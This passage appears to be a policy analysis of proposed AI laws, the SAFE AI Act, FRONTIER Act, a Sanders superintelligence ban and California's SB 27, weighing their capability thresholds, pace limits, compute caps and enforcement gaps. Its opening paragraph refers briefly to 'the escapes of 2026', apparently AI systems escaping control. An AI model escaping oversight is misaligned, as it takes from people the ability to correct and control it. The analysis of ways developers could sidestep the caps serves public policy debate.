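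None of these is quite an if-then commitment, because an official could often choose how to respond. This discretion is useful when no written threshold covers a danger, as with the escapes of 2026, but a company could also lobby the official just when the response was due. Binding standards like those in the SAFE AI Act would leave less room for lobbying, depending on how precisely the government wrote them.

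### The first federal draft with a speed limit

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of these three that directly addresses the pace of AI development. CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and could require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Together with the deployment standards, they give the draft both an alarm and a brake, and CAISI could adjust the brake based on its evaluators' findings.

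However, CAISI would not have to use the power, and if it never set a bound, the law would have only its alarm. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the bill became law in January 2027, the pace limits probably could not begin before July 2028.

Whether that is too late depends on the forecast. METR's projection of almost full automation by 2032 would leave several years. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a superhuman AI researcher much sooner, with median dates in 2027. If they are right, only the emergency power would be available when recursive self-improvement began, so the United States would be relying on a fire alarm.

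The bill is also a long way from passing. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented only an outline on November 19, and the sponsors were still asking experts for comments. One Republican, Celeste Maloy, supports it. Any bill that has not passed when a new Congress convenes in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, described the seven weeks between the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act and its introduction as fast for Congress on any subject.

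None of the three proposals would now override stronger state laws, so states could still act in the meantime. Jacobs describes hers as "a floor – not a ceiling". The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would start restraining development without a later decision by a regulator. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The pause is a brake with the limit set to zero, and the list of traits works like a set of thresholds that trigger prohibition. As the article's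 title suggests, critics think existing systems would already meet some of the conditions. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders has recently repeated his call for a pause and a ban.

### A continuous brake in California

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 is the most direct attempt to legislate a continuous brake. From April 1, 2027, it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier AI research and development, and make them wait before using a new model for that work. While waiting, a developer could still train, test and sell the model, and use it for safety and security.

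Under SB 27, the California Office of Emergency Services could, from July 2027, limit progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of compute for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects the limits could eventually include a ceiling on capability itself. Companies would have to report on their models' capabilities, their allocation of compute and how much AI speeds up their staff, giving the state some evidence for adjusting the brake. Unlike the SAFE AI Act, SB 27 would start with limits in force and add the regulator's discretion later.

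Mowshowitz would not have supported such a bill a year earlier because he feared the state would apply it badly or too aggressively. He endorses it now because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, also support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. They hope that it might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so, but they find several ways around it.

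The largest gap is that the waiting period and the cap cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Better algorithms keep making small models stronger, so a company could train a new model just below that threshold and use it for research immediately. Lifland and colleagues think such a model could probably already outperform the older, larger models that a waiting period of several months would allow. A startup could also do research with a large developer's newest model and pass on the results.

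Enforcement would be weak at first. The bill requires independent checks on the companies' compute reports only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator would have no auditing power of its own in the meantime. Each developer could choose how to count its computing operations, which would favor companies that have many types of chip and are good at accounting.

The bill also leaves blank the two numbers that matter most, the size of the cap and the length of the wait. A 15% cap would force Larsen and Dean's example company to give up most of its capability research, while a 60% cap would hardly affect it.
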